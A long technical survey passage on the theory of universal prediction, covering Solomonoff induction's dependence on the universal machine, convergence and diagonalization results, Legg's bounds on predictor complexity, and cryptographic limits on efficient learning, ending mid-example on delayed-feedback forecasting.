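Changing the universal machine can reverse which of two sequences has the shorter program. Suppose that on an ordinary machine $U$ the shortest program for endless zeros has 10 bits, and the shortest program for ten zeros followed by endless ones has 20. Let $G$ be a machine that runs its input on $U$, prints the first ten output bits unchanged, and flips every later bit. On $G$, the 10-bit program prints ten zeros and then endless ones, and the 20-bit program prints endless zeros. These are the shortest programs for the two sequences on $G$, because a shorter program for either one would print the other on $U$, contradicting the assumed lengths.

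$G$ is also universal. It can simulate any machine $T$ when given the description of a machine that runs $T$ and flips every output bit after the tenth, because $G$ flips those bits back. If the flipping instruction takes 30 bits, the constant for translating programs between $U$ and $G$ is about 30 bits in both directions.

After ten zeros, $M_G$ swaps the probabilities that $M_U$ gives to zero and one. If $M_U$ gives another zero a probability of 95 per cent, $M_G$ gives 95 per cent to a one. If more zeros follow, $M_G$ soon starts to predict zeros, much as $M_U$ would start to predict ones after ten zeros and a run of ones.

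Suppose the flip happens at step $10^{100}$ instead of step 10. The instruction becomes only slightly longer, since $10^{100}$ has a short description. The two priors give exactly the same probability to every string of up to $10^{100}$ bits, so no one will ever collect enough data to distinguish them. But if the sequence reaches that step as a string of zeros, the two priors give opposite predictions for the next bit.

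It's tempting to reject $G$ because it is just $U$ with a pointless extra instruction. But on $G$ the description of $U$ is the one that needs the extra instruction, as with "green" in a language that starts from "grue". Without a principled reason to prefer a natural machine, as Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues, the theory gives no reason to expect an eleventh zero. (For agents the choice can do lasting harm, since some machines yield priors that freeze an agent's behavior.)

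### Agreement in the long run

The usual answer to the arbitrary choice of universal machine is that different universal priors come to agree as data accumulate. For some constant $c$, the priors $U$ and $V$ each give every event at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the other gives it, so no event has positive probability under one and zero under the other. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, each prior therefore gives probability 1 to their forecasts converging uniformly over all events, including those about the infinite future.

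If the data come from a computable source, the predictions from both priors also converge to the true next-step probabilities. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) bounds the probability of a large total error. The error at each step is the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The expected total is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the source, and the probability that the total exceeds this bound by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$. For $w=2^{-100}$, the expected total is at most 69.3, and the probability of a total above 89.3 is less than 1 in 22,000.

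The differences between $M$'s probabilities and the true ones go to zero, but small probabilities can still be off by a large factor. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, a source prints a one at step $n$ with probability $\tfrac12 n^{-3}$ and otherwise a zero. About 45 per cent of the time it prints only zeros. On that sequence, the probability $M$ gives to a one at step $n$ is of order $2^{-K(n)}$, which is at least of order $1/n^2$. At step one million, $M$ therefore overstates the chance of a one by a factor of at least about a million, ignoring constants, and the factor keeps growing.

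### Random sequences on which a universal prior fails

Convergence "with probability 1" also allows exceptions, and it leaves open whether they are all freak sequences, such as endless heads from a fair coin. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard definition of an individual sequence that is not a freak. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to a source $\mu$ if the probability $M$ assigns to each opening segment never exceeds some fixed multiple of the probability $\mu$ assigns to it. For a fair coin, this means that no program can compress any opening segment by more than a fixed number of bits.

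A textbook contained a purported proof that $M$ converges on every such sequence. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the proof had an unfixable gap, because the result fails for some universal priors, as a counterexample by Hutter and Muchnik shows.

A sequence $\alpha$ can be built one bit at a time from a universal prior $M$. The $n$th bit is 0 if $M$ gives the first $n-1$ bits followed by 0 a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. The first $n-1$ bits have a probability of at most $2^{-(n-1)}$, so the probabilities of their two extensions cannot both exceed $2^{-n}$. $M$ therefore never gives the first $n$ bits of $\alpha$ more than the $2^{-n}$ that a fair coin would give them, which makes $\alpha$ random.

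An algorithm can approach $\alpha$ from one side, because as its estimates of $M$ rise, its estimate of $\alpha$ moves only forward in alphabetical order. Hutter and Muchnik use this to define a second predictor $\nu$, which spreads its probability evenly over all sequences that come alphabetically before $\alpha$. Wherever $\alpha$ has a 0, all sequences that match $\alpha$ up to that point and then have a 1 come after it, so $\nu$ assigns them zero probability and predicts the 0 with certainty.

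Mixing eight parts of $\nu$ with one part of $M$ gives a universal prior, because the mixture contains $M$ with a fixed weight. On $\alpha$, this prior assigns a probability of at least $\tfrac23$ to each 0 that precedes a 1, although the correct probability is one half. Such zeros continue to make up a substantial fraction of the sequence.

*On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that no universal mixture converges on all random sequences. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the negative results from the fair coin to any computable source whose forecasts stay between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon$. Hutter and Muchnik found a prior that converges on every random sequence of every computable source, but it isn't universal.

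This exception is small in practice, because no program prints $\alpha$ and a fair coin has probability zero of producing it. Even on $\alpha$, the mixture's total log loss stays within a constant of the fair coin's, because $\alpha$ is random and the mixture is universal. Neth accepts that universal priors need not agree on every sequence and bases his argument instead on the fact that none of them is computable.

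### The diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Let $p$ be a computable predictor that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. A program $q$ runs $p$ on the empty string and prints the opposite of its guess. It then runs $p$ on that bit, prints the opposite of the new guess, and continues forever, so $p$ is wrong about every bit that $q$ prints.

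Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, bounds the complexity of a sequence that a predictor $p$ gets wrong at every step. The program $q$ that generates this sequence consists of $p$ and a few fixed instructions, which feed the output so far back to $p$ and flip its guess. If those instructions take 50 bits, a 5,000-bit predictor is wrong at every step of some sequence with a program of at most 5,050 bits.

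Forecasting with probabilities doesn't help, because $q$ then prints whichever bit $p$ gives the lower probability, as in the proof that $M$ is incomputable. As a result, $p$ gives the whole sequence probability zero. For example, if $p$ is Laplace's rule of succession and $q$ prints 0 when the two bits tie, the rule first gives each bit probability one half, so $q$ prints 0. The rule then gives 0 the higher probability, so $q$ prints 1, which restores the tie. The sequence is therefore 010101…, and the rule gives its first 20 bits a probability of 1 in 3.9 million, compared with 1 in 1.05 million for a fair coin.

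The diagonal sequence of a stronger predictor is harder to compute. Consider a mixture over all programs of at most 1,000 bits, with a limit of a million steps for each prediction. The two limits and some instructions are enough to specify this mixture, and they could plausibly fit in well under 1,000 bits. If so, its diagonal sequence has a program within the length limit. But that program must run the entire mixture to choose each bit, which takes far more than a million steps.

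The argument does not apply to $M$ because no algorithm computes its forecasts. As Hutter (2005) explains in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, $M$ dominates every prior that an algorithm can approximate from below and is itself such a prior, whereas no computable prior dominates all computable priors.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that weakening what counts as "computable" does not avoid diagonalization. The forecasts of $M$ are still limit computable, so one can construct a sequence against them as before, and an algorithm can compute each of its bits in the limit too. $M$ does little better than chance on this sequence. So although $M$ succeeds on all computable sources, it fails on some sequences that are computable in the same weak sense as its own forecasts. In *Universal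 prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's definition does not amount to a universal prediction method.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all universal priors converge, and the objection that the priors are incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers are incompatible. Universal priors converge in the long run by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, because none of them gives probability zero to an event that another gives positive probability. But an agent that has to make forecasts can use only a computable approximation. By the diagonal argument, every such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. The theorem then no longer applies, and the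 two approximations may disagree forever.

Two computable approximations can move towards maximal disagreement on the same data. Let $A$ be any computable approximation and $D$ its diagonal sequence. Let $B$ put half its weight on $A$ and half on the hypothesis that the data will be $D$. $B$ is also computable, and its total log loss never exceeds that of $A$ by more than one bit. $B$ assigns $D$ a probability of 50 per cent from the start. If the data do follow $D$, then after 20 bits $B$ assigns a probability above 0.999999 to $D$ continuing forever, while $A$ still assigns it zero. Neth cites a general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that if one prior allows an event that another excludes, the first assigns some positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement on shared evidence.

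A defender of Solomonoff induction could argue that an agent's prior need not be computable. The agent's real probabilities would be those of $M$, and the approximations would only be tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, because anything it represents or acts on results from some computation. Spending more computing time on each forecast as the data grow does not help either. If a program decides how much time to spend, the whole procedure is still a single computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

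Another reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible. Suppose two learners use different machines, each with a limit of 1,000 bits, and simulating either machine on the other takes 30 bits. Any program of up to 970 bits on one machine has a counterpart within the other learner's limit, if the simulation is fast enough. When such a program prints the sequence, both learners' forecasts converge to the right ones and therefore to each other. Neth answers that any such restriction rules out some computable sequences in advance, and that the point of Solomonoff's theory was to avoid such assumptions.

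He is right about that, but how much the extra assumption matters depends on what one wants from the theory. Needing it rules out the claim that a usable learner can detect every computable pattern. It makes no difference to someone like Bushnaq, who already assumes that the data are efficiently predictable. $A$ and $B$ disagree on a sequence that takes longer to compute than $A$'s forecasts, and Neth claims only that agreement is not guaranteed, not that approximations will usually diverge.

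The convergence reply is also weaker than the dilemma makes it seem, even for exact universal priors. Neth grants it for the sake of argument but notes that it doesn't address the short run. Neither exact universal priors nor their approximations give a learner with 200 bits of data a reason to trust its choice of universal machine.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Since no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, Legg considers the more modest aim of learning all the simple ones. He says a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. He allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

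A complex sequence is not necessarily hard to learn. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if a million patternless bits come first. A slightly longer program can learn every repeating sequence, however complex the repeating block. These examples raise the question of whether a short predictor could learn every sequence that a program of up to 10,000 bits can generate.

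Legg proves that there isn't one. Suppose $p$ learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$. Its diagonal sequence is one that it doesn't learn, so that sequence has a complexity above $n$. But the diagonal sequence is at most a constant $c$ more complex than $p$. Therefore

$$K(p)>n-c.$$

With $c=50$, a predictor that learns everything up to 10,000 bits has a complexity of at least 9,950 bits itself.

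Predictors of nearly this size exist. Legg's construction stores one number $h$, which counts how many programs of at most $n$ bits print infinite sequences. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel and waits until $h$ of them have printed far enough. It then follows the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. Storing $h$ solves the problem of slow programs because the predictor can use it to decide when to stop waiting. Early on, programs that later stop may be among the first $h$, but they drop out as the sequence grows. Storing $h$ takes about $n+2\log_2 n$ bits, so for $n=1{,}000$ the predictor needs roughly 1,021 bits plus a constant.

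No algorithm can calculate $h$ for every $n$, and a learner cannot infer it from the data either. Legg also proves that predictors need such built-in information to learn some individual sequences. He takes all predictors shorter than $n$ bits and defines a new predictor that always copies the one with the fewest errors so far. He then considers the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the new predictor's prediction. The predictor being copied is wrong at every step, so each of the short predictors makes infinitely many errors and fails to learn the sequence, although the sequence's complexity is only about $n$ bits.

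### Predictors whose power nobody can prove

Legg's last theorem concerns what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Given a number $n$ and a formal system of axioms that proves only true statements, a search program goes through all the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$. It then prints that predictor.

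The search program needs only the axioms, some instructions and the number $n$, which takes on the order of $\log n$ bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor whose complexity must be about $n$. Suppose the axioms and instructions take 900 bits, $n$ takes 20, and the constant $c$ is again 50. At $n=1{,}000$, the program would describe in 920 bits a predictor whose complexity must exceed 950. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and no such proof exists for any predictor. Legg puts the real threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable machines and axioms.

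Legg's construction still guarantees that suitable predictors exist for every $n$. Someone could write one down by guessing $h$ correctly, but no proof from those axioms could confirm the guess. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

That conclusion is too strong for learners with a more limited aim, because only sequences that are extremely slow to compute cause the difficulty. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all sufficiently large $n$. Any other computable time limit could replace $2^n$. After $n$ bits of data, his predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the data. By the hundredth bit, a single prediction can take about $6\times10^{60}$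 steps.

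## Learning in polynomial time

Legg's predictor is short and learns a wide range of sequences, but its running time roughly quadruples with each additional bit of data. A practical learner must run in something closer to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The main obstacle is the search for programs, since even a short, fast program may be impossible to find quickly.

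### A sequence from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string. It is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose a generator $G$ stretches a uniformly random 128-bit seed into 16,384 bits, and a learner sees the output one bit at a time.

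A learner who knows $G$ and has unlimited time can start with all $2^{128}$ seeds and discard those that disagree with the data. Each bit eliminates about half of the remaining seeds. After 64 bits, about $2^{64}$ seeds still fit, and they split almost evenly on the next bit. Each gives a program as short as the true one. A single-program predictor that found one of these seeds would still do no better than chance on the 65th bit, because the seed would almost certainly be wrong.

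The forecasts improve only once the data have eliminated nearly every wrong seed. If the outputs of the wrong seeds behave like independent coin flips, the averages are:

| Bits seen | Wrong seeds that still fit | Probability given to the correct next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 0.500 |
| 120 | 256 | 0.502 |
| 124 | 16 | 0.531 |
| 128 | 1 | 0.816 |
| 132 | 0.06 | 0.985 |
| 138 | 0.001 | 0.9998 |

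$M$ needs a little more data because it also has to identify the generator. It is nearly certain of each bit after about 150 bits if the code for $G$ takes 10 bits, and after about 1,150 if the code takes 1,000.

If $G$ is secure, a polynomial-time learner's accuracy stays near one half throughout. Any good predictor could be used to test for pseudorandomness. The test picks a random position, gives the predictor the bits before it, and checks the predictor's guess. On coin flips, the guess is right exactly half the time. A predictor that was right 51 per cent of the time on outputs of $G$ would therefore distinguish them from coin flips, which contradicts the security of $G$. Andrew Yao proved a converse. In the version given by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a test with advantage $\varepsilon$ on $\ell$ bits yields a next-bit predictor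 that beats guessing by at least $\varepsilon/2\ell$ on average.

The learner thus has a log loss of about 16,384 bits over the whole output, while $M$ has a log loss of at most 1,128 bits, even with the longer code for $G$. Speed priors do not help, because $G$ is fast and the hard part is finding the seed. A learner that holds a million random seeds will have ruled out nearly all of them after 20 bits. Levin search, which divides running time among programs by length much as FAST does, needs on the order of $2^{\ell(p)}$ times the running time of program $p$ to find it. At a trillion seeds per second, trying all $2^{128}$ would take about $10^{19}$ years.

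Someone who has the seed can predict every bit with a short, fast program. So if secure generators exist, no polynomial-time learner can compete with all efficient predictors. This is consistent with Vovk's result because that result concerns a fixed source and unlimited data. A mixture that adds one program after each bit can run in polynomial time and will eventually include any given program. But if it adds programs in order of length, it would reach a 1,128-bit program only after about $2^{1128}$ bits, and the output of $G$ ends long before that.

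### One-way functions

A function $f$ is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert. Liu and Pass (2020) give the standard definition in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. "Easy to compute" means that some polynomial-time algorithm computes $f$. "Hard to invert" means that, for every constant $c$, any randomised polynomial-time algorithm given $f(x)$ for a random $n$-bit $x$ finds an input that $f$ maps to $f(x)$ with probability less than $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough.

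By definition, the function must be hard to invert on average over random inputs, not just on a few rare outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could factor it quickly, so cryptographers also use candidates based on lattice problems.

Secure pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A secure generator's map from seed to output must itself be hard to invert, because an algorithm that recovered seeds could distinguish the outputs from random strings. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved the harder direction by showing how to build a generator from any one-way function.

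No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. The failure of the polynomial-time learner is therefore conditional, though on an assumption that most of modern cryptography also needs. (For a fixed seed length of 128 bits, the theory strictly says nothing, since it concerns families of generators with ever longer seeds. The example assumes that no practical attack exists at this length.)

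Goldberg and colleagues argue that practical machine learning is not evidence against this pessimism, because the hardness results apply to learners that must handle all efficiently computable rules. Nobody has shown that practical methods can handle all such rules, and these methods are not known to break standard cryptography.

In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) tested a search system on sequences that nobody designed to be unpredictable. The system looked for programs that compress the visible part of a sequence and correctly predict a hidden part. It succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata, including the chaotic Rule 30. Many of these targets are duplicates, and the successes cover only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. Silva also states that if one-way functions exist, some family of targets has short, fast programs, yet every polynomial-time method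 misses almost all of its members. This is consistent with the search results because the family is specially constructed.

### Drawing likely continuations

Suppose a known process turns coin flips into data in polynomial time, as $G$ does with its seed. Extrapolating the process means taking the beginning of its output and drawing a continuation with about the same probability as the process would. Universal extrapolation is possible if every such process has a polynomial-time extrapolator. According to Liu and Pass, Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

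Inversion is enough because inverting the function that maps the process's coin flips to the first $i$ bits of its output yields coin flips that reproduce the data. An arbitrary solution might continue in an atypical way, so the extrapolator needs a random one. Impagliazzo and Luby showed that if all candidate one-way functions can be inverted, one can also sample nearly uniformly from the inputs that fit. Running the process on the sampled coin flips gives the continuation.

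This is one draw from the posterior, as in the earlier discussion of single-program prediction. With $G$, the extrapolator would return one of about $2^{64}$ seeds after seeing 64 bits, and almost always the true seed after 150. Conversely, a fast extrapolator would break $G$, because its continuation after 150 bits would match $G$'s output but would almost never match coin flips.

The equivalence allows a separate extrapolator for each process, and an extrapolator may fail on rare outputs. If one-way functions exist, there is a process on which every polynomial-time extrapolator fails, but many other processes may still be easy to extrapolate.

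One approach to unknown sources is to extrapolate a process that picks a random $s$-bit program and runs it for a limited time. This is a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's predictor. But its guarantee is an average over sources, so it can fail badly on a rare source, as Li and Teng's trained networks can. Each source accounts for roughly $2^{-s}$ of the process's data, so avoiding such failures requires a failure rate well below $2^{-s}$. If the running time is polynomial in the inverse of the failure rate, this may be feasible for $s=20$ but not for $s=100$.

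Learning can be hard even when the learner has the source's code. In white-box learning, the learner has a program that generates examples together with their labels, and must find the label of a given example. The program may produce both from the same coin flips, so the label can be hard to compute from the example alone, even though the program is easy to run. Goldberg and colleagues, who use the term "white-box learning", show that learning the best possible rule in this setting is feasible exactly when a variant of one-way functions, which may depend on a public string, does not exist.

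### Measuring complexity under a time limit

Time-bounded complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. It is computable, unlike $K$, because one can run every program for $t$ steps, but this takes exponential time.

A fast algorithm for $K^t$ would break every pseudorandom generator, because it could distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. Suppose a generator $G$ has a 1,000-bit code and expands a 128-bit seed into 16,384 bits. If $t$ allows enough steps to run $G$, each output has a complexity of at most about 1,128. Almost every string of 16,384 coin flips has a complexity close to 16,384, because there are too few short programs to print more than a tiny fraction of them. Kabanets and Cai, and Allender and colleagues, earlier used this argument to show that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm computes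 $K^t$ correctly on every string, for large enough polynomial $t$.

That is a worst-case result. An algorithm that is correct on most strings could still be wrong on every output of $G$, since those outputs make up only one in $2^{16256}$ of all strings of that length. Liu and Pass proved an average-case result. For every polynomial $t(n)\ge(1+\varepsilon)n$, with $\varepsilon>0$ fixed, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that there is a polynomial $p$ such that every randomised polynomial-time algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least $1/p(n)$ of the $n$-bit strings, for all sufficiently large $n$.

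The word "mildly" matters because an approximate answer is usually trivial to find. Fewer than one in a million 1,000-bit strings have a complexity below 980, so an algorithm that always answers 1,000 is nearly right almost every time. The theorem is about the errors that remain.

Liu and Pass construct a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$. The function takes a length $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps, and returns $\ell$ together with the output. Inverting it on $(\ell,z)$ means finding an $\ell$-bit program that prints $z$ within $t$ steps, and the smallest $\ell$ for which such a program exists is $K^t(z)$. Although the function's outputs are not uniformly distributed, a counting argument shows that no string is much rarer among them than among uniformly random strings. An inverter that seldom fails on the function's outputs therefore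 seldom fails on random strings.

The other direction needs a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and loses little of the seed's randomness. Suppose it turns 1,000 bits into 1,030 without ever giving two seeds the same output. Its outputs then make up about a billionth of all 1,030-bit strings. An algorithm that errs on at most one string in a trillion can err on only about one output in a thousand, so it still works on the pseudorandom strings. (In the actual proof, the stretch grows with the logarithm of the seed's length, so that it eventually exceeds the fixed cost of the generator's code.)

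The existence of some strings whose $K^t$ is hard to compute does not by itself imply that one-way functions exist. Hirahara proved in 2018 that worst-case hardness of approximating $K^t$ implies a kind of average-case hardness, but only against algorithms that never answer wrongly, though they may decline to answer. Liu and Pass need hardness against algorithms that may err. They illustrate the difference with random logical formulas that have 1,000 clauses per variable. Almost none of these can be satisfied, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is nearly always right, but it does not prove any particular formula unsatisfiable.

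### Learning every efficient source

Goldberg and colleagues define a stronger task, in which a single learner must work for every efficient source without being told which one produced the data. A source is any randomised program of at most $s$ bits that runs for at most $t$ steps and prints $m$ blocks of $n$ bits. At a random position in the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's distribution for the next block must give every event a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The guarantee is worst-case over sources but average-case over positions and the data from each source.

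A 2026 theorem of Hirahara and Nanashima, which the survey presents, shows that estimating complexity would be enough for this. It assumes a randomised polynomial-time algorithm $A$ that, for every string $x$ of length $n$ and every time limit $t$, satisfies

$$K(x)\le A(x,t)\le K^t(x)+O(\log n)$$

with probability at least two thirds. The algorithm does not have to compute $K(x)$, which is impossible, but only to find some number in this range. From this assumption, it follows that a polynomial-time learner exists whenever the sequence is long enough, with $m$ of order $n^2s\,\varepsilon^{-6}\delta^{-5}$ up to logarithmic factors.

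For one-bit blocks, a source of $s=1{,}000$ bits and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the polynomial-time learner needs about $10^{14}$ blocks, ignoring constants. Solomonoff induction with unlimited time needs on the order of $s\,\varepsilon^{-2}\delta^{-1}$, or a million. It is an open problem whether a polynomial-time learner can match the smaller figure under the same assumption.

The obvious method is to draw random programs with a time limit, condition on all the data so far, and predict with the result. The known procedure for this takes time exponential in the "computational depth" of the data, which is roughly the number of extra bits a description needs if it has to run quickly. For an $s$-bit source, the depth can be of order $s$.

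Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this problem by dividing the history into long stretches. Programs may read all the earlier stretches as input, and the learner conditions only on the data in the current one. Under the theorem's assumption, the depth of the whole sequence is spread over its stretches, so a typical stretch has a depth of only about $\log t$, and the learner can handle it in polynomial time. In a simpler version of the proof, which works for constant $\delta$, a source with a time limit of about a million steps and the values above would need about 50 stretches of 20,000 blocks each. Each stretch adds an error of about $\log t$, or 20 bits, which averages 0.001 bits per block. If every block were its own stretch, each block would add that error, and the proof would guarantee nothing useful.

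The assumption is almost certainly false if current cryptography is sound. Algorithm $A$ would give outputs of $G$ a value not far above 1,128 and coin flips a value near 16,384, so it could tell them apart and would break $G$. The theorem is still useful because it shows what efficient prediction would require, and the same methods may work for narrower classes of sources.

Goldberg and colleagues also list several learning tasks that are easier than this one. An efficient learner for every source would give an efficient learner for distributions from independent samples, which would in turn give one that predicts labels almost as well as the best rule in a class. The easiest task on their list is to predict labels slightly better than chance when the rule and the examples are drawn from distributions that can be sampled efficiently. If an efficient learner could do even this, one-way functions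 would not exist. The proof takes the rule to be a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose values look random to anyone without the key. A learner that predicted these values better than chance would distinguish them from random ones.

In the other direction, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton showed in 1993 how to turn an algorithm that breaks a pseudorandom generator into a learner. Their generator picks a random rule and random examples, then outputs the examples with their labels. If an algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin flips, Yao's argument turns it into a predictor of labels. The algorithm must work at every sufficiently large length, and the resulting learner succeeds only on average over rules. The worst-case guarantee for every source comes from the much stronger assumption about $A$. Goldberg and colleagues leave open exactly how these learning tasks relate to standard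 assumptions about computation.

### Predicting labels when the inputs are unpredictable

Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, obtain a guarantee that holds even if one-way functions exist. In each of $T$ rounds, their learner sees an input, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and then learns the true label. It does not have to predict the inputs, which may depend on one another in complicated ways, provided that some program, unknown to the learner, can generate them within a known polynomial time limit.

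The labels must come from a function that is fixed before the inputs are drawn and belongs to a known class. The bound depends on the VC dimension $d$ of this class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "label 1 if the number exceeds $\theta$", one for each threshold $\theta$, has $d=1$. The learner also needs an oracle that takes any set of labeled inputs and finds a function in the class consistent with them, if one exists.

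Even thresholds are hard to learn if the inputs can be arbitrary. The inputs can follow a binary search for $\theta$, with each new input falling in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie. If $\theta$ is random, the learner then can't predict any label better than chance. But a program that generates such a sequence for $T$ rounds has to contain about $T$ digits of $\theta$, so it is long.

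The method of Voitovych and colleagues has three steps:

1. The learner generates artificial inputs by choosing a random program, giving it random bits and running it for a limited time. This samples from a time-bounded universal distribution.
2. It lists every way that functions in the class can label the artificial inputs, and trains one hypothesis on each labelling. With $N$ inputs there are at most about $N^d$ labellings.
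3. In the real rounds, it picks hypotheses at random according to weights, and lowers the weight of each hypothesis that makes a mistake.

One of the labellings in the second step agrees with the true rule on all the artificial inputs, so the hypothesis trained on it is wrong on few inputs from the universal distribution. That distribution gives every sequence of inputs at least about $1/(K^22^K)$ times the probability that the real source gives it, where $K$ is here the length in bits of the shortest program that samples the source within the time limit. The hypothesis is therefore also accurate on the real inputs if the learner draws enough artificial ones. The expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times

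$$d\log T+d\,K^2\,2^{K},$$

and the running time is polynomial in $T^d$ and in the time limit on the source.

Ignoring the constant, the second term is about 420 million when $d=1$ and $K=20$, which is 4 per cent of ten billion rounds or 0.04 per cent of a trillion. With $K=100$ it is about $10^{34}$, so the bound is useless in practice. For an exponential-time version of the learner, the bound has $K$ in place of $K^2 2^K$.

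Random seeds do not count towards $K$ because the source draws them by flipping coins. If the inputs are numbers made from the output of a pseudorandom generator with a 20-bit code, the learner can find the threshold even though it cannot predict the next number.

The learner never has to calculate how probable the observed inputs are under the universal distribution, or work out which programs fit them. Drawing fresh samples is easy, but drawing a continuation of given data is the extrapolation problem, which is hard if one-way functions exist. Drawing continuations is easy for some families of sources, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise. For these families, Voitovych and colleagues give a different algorithm that makes at most on the order of $\sqrt T$ more mistakes than the best function in the class, even if no function in the class fits all the labels.

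Learning from fresh samples alone requires the true rule to belong to the class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that otherwise any learner limited to such samples can make more mistakes than the best function in the class, by a constant fraction of the rounds, even when the class contains only thresholds.

Pseudorandom labels remain unpredictable, consistent with the cryptographic results. A class of $2^{128}$ keyed functions has a VC dimension $d$ of at most 128, but if $d$ is close to 128, a running time of order $T^d$ is infeasible. The oracle would also have to find a key that fits the labels, which is the original search problem.

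Like the earlier bounds on total error, this one allows mistakes to come late, for example when a source switches from outdoor to indoor pictures after a trillion rounds.

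## Predicting computations too long to run

A fast learner can't predict pseudorandom data because it lacks the seed. A learner that has the entire program may do no better if it doesn't have time to run it. For example, standard algorithms compute the digits of π, but nobody can use them to find the digit at position $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The learner can still run the program on smaller inputs and use any patterns in the results to forecast the larger cases.

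### Three levels of difficulty

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant treats this as the problem of finding the right resource-bounded version of Solomonoff induction. In his setup, an environment $E$ is a program that takes a number $n$ and outputs a bit $E(n)$. A forecaster receives the code of $E$ and $n$, and outputs a probability that $E(n) = 1$. It may use time of order $A(n)^2$, where $A$ is a fast-growing function. It is compared with programs that use time of order $A(n)$, so it has enough time to simulate many of them.

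At Garrabrant's first level, $E(n)$ takes at most $A(n+1)$ steps. The forecaster has only about $A(n)^2$ steps at question $n$, which is far fewer, but it can compute all the earlier answers. Suppose $A(n)=2^{3^n}$. At question 3 the forecaster has about $2^{54}$ steps, while $E(3)$ may need $2^{81}$. At question 4 it has about $2^{162}$ steps and can easily compute $E(3)$. This is close to ordinary sequence prediction, and Garrabrant considered the level almost completely solved.

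At the second level, $E$ halts on every input but may take any amount of time. At the third, $E$ may run forever on some inputs, and only the inputs on which it halts count towards the score. The environment that matters most to Garrabrant is at the third level. It outputs 1 if $n$ encodes a provable mathematical statement, outputs 0 if the statement is disprovable, and runs forever if it is neither.

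### When answers arrive late

The second level is much harder than the first because the forecaster has to make many forecasts before it can check its earlier ones. If $A$ is the same as before and $E(n)$ takes $A(10^n)$ steps, then at question one million the forecaster can compute only the first six answers, so 999,993 of its earlier forecasts remain unchecked.

Six answers still leave many rival programs. Among $2^{20}$ programs whose answers resemble independent coin flips, about 16,000 match all six, and they disagree about later questions. A contrived program can also answer correctly through question 6 and incorrectly from question 7 on. With immediate feedback, its first error would count against it at once. Here the answer to question 7 arrives only at question ten million, after the program has given nearly ten million wrong answers.

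The proof of the total error bound fails for the same reason. It multiplies forecasts that each take all the earlier answers into account, but here the learner makes forecasts before some earlier answers have arrived. If every answer arrives within 1,000 steps, the learner can handle the delay by running 1,000 copies of the mixture in rotation, so that each copy gets the result of its last forecast before it makes another. If the true program is 100 bits long, the weighted majority in each copy errs at most 100 times, for a total of at most 100,000 errors. When delays keep growing, no fixed number of copies is enough.

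*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that late feedback can also make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. In its example, forecasters predict the first of a series of fair coins once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and they see how each coin landed only after their last prediction of it. The best forecast is always one half, which has a squared error of $\tfrac14$ each time. A "gambler" always forecasts heads with certainty.

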